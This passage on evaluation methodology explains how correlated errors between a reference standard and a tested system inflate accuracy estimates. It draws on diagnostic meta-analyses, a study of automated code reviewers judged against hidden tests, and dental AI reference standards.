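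Partial overlap in errors also distorts the estimated rates. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference test. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the estimated difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference test's errors and the other did not. Similarly, a model that repeats the annotators' mistakes has an unfair advantage over one that does not.

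Replacing the experts with a larger set of tests doesn't remove the problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses hidden tests to measure how well automated reviewers find faulty code. It calls a flag on code that passes those tests a "false positive", but doesn't take it as proof that the reviewer was wrong, because the tests can be incomplete or mistaken.

As when checking references, the best protection is for the experts to work out each answer independently, although they may still share a mistaken belief with the reference's author. For studies of dental X-rays, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* distinguishes a standard's independence from its accuracy, and accepts a standard that is not independent if the study claims only agreement with it. Similarly, if experts have judged code only by comparing it with the reference,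 the corrected score estimates how often the code agrees with the reference, not how often it answers the query.
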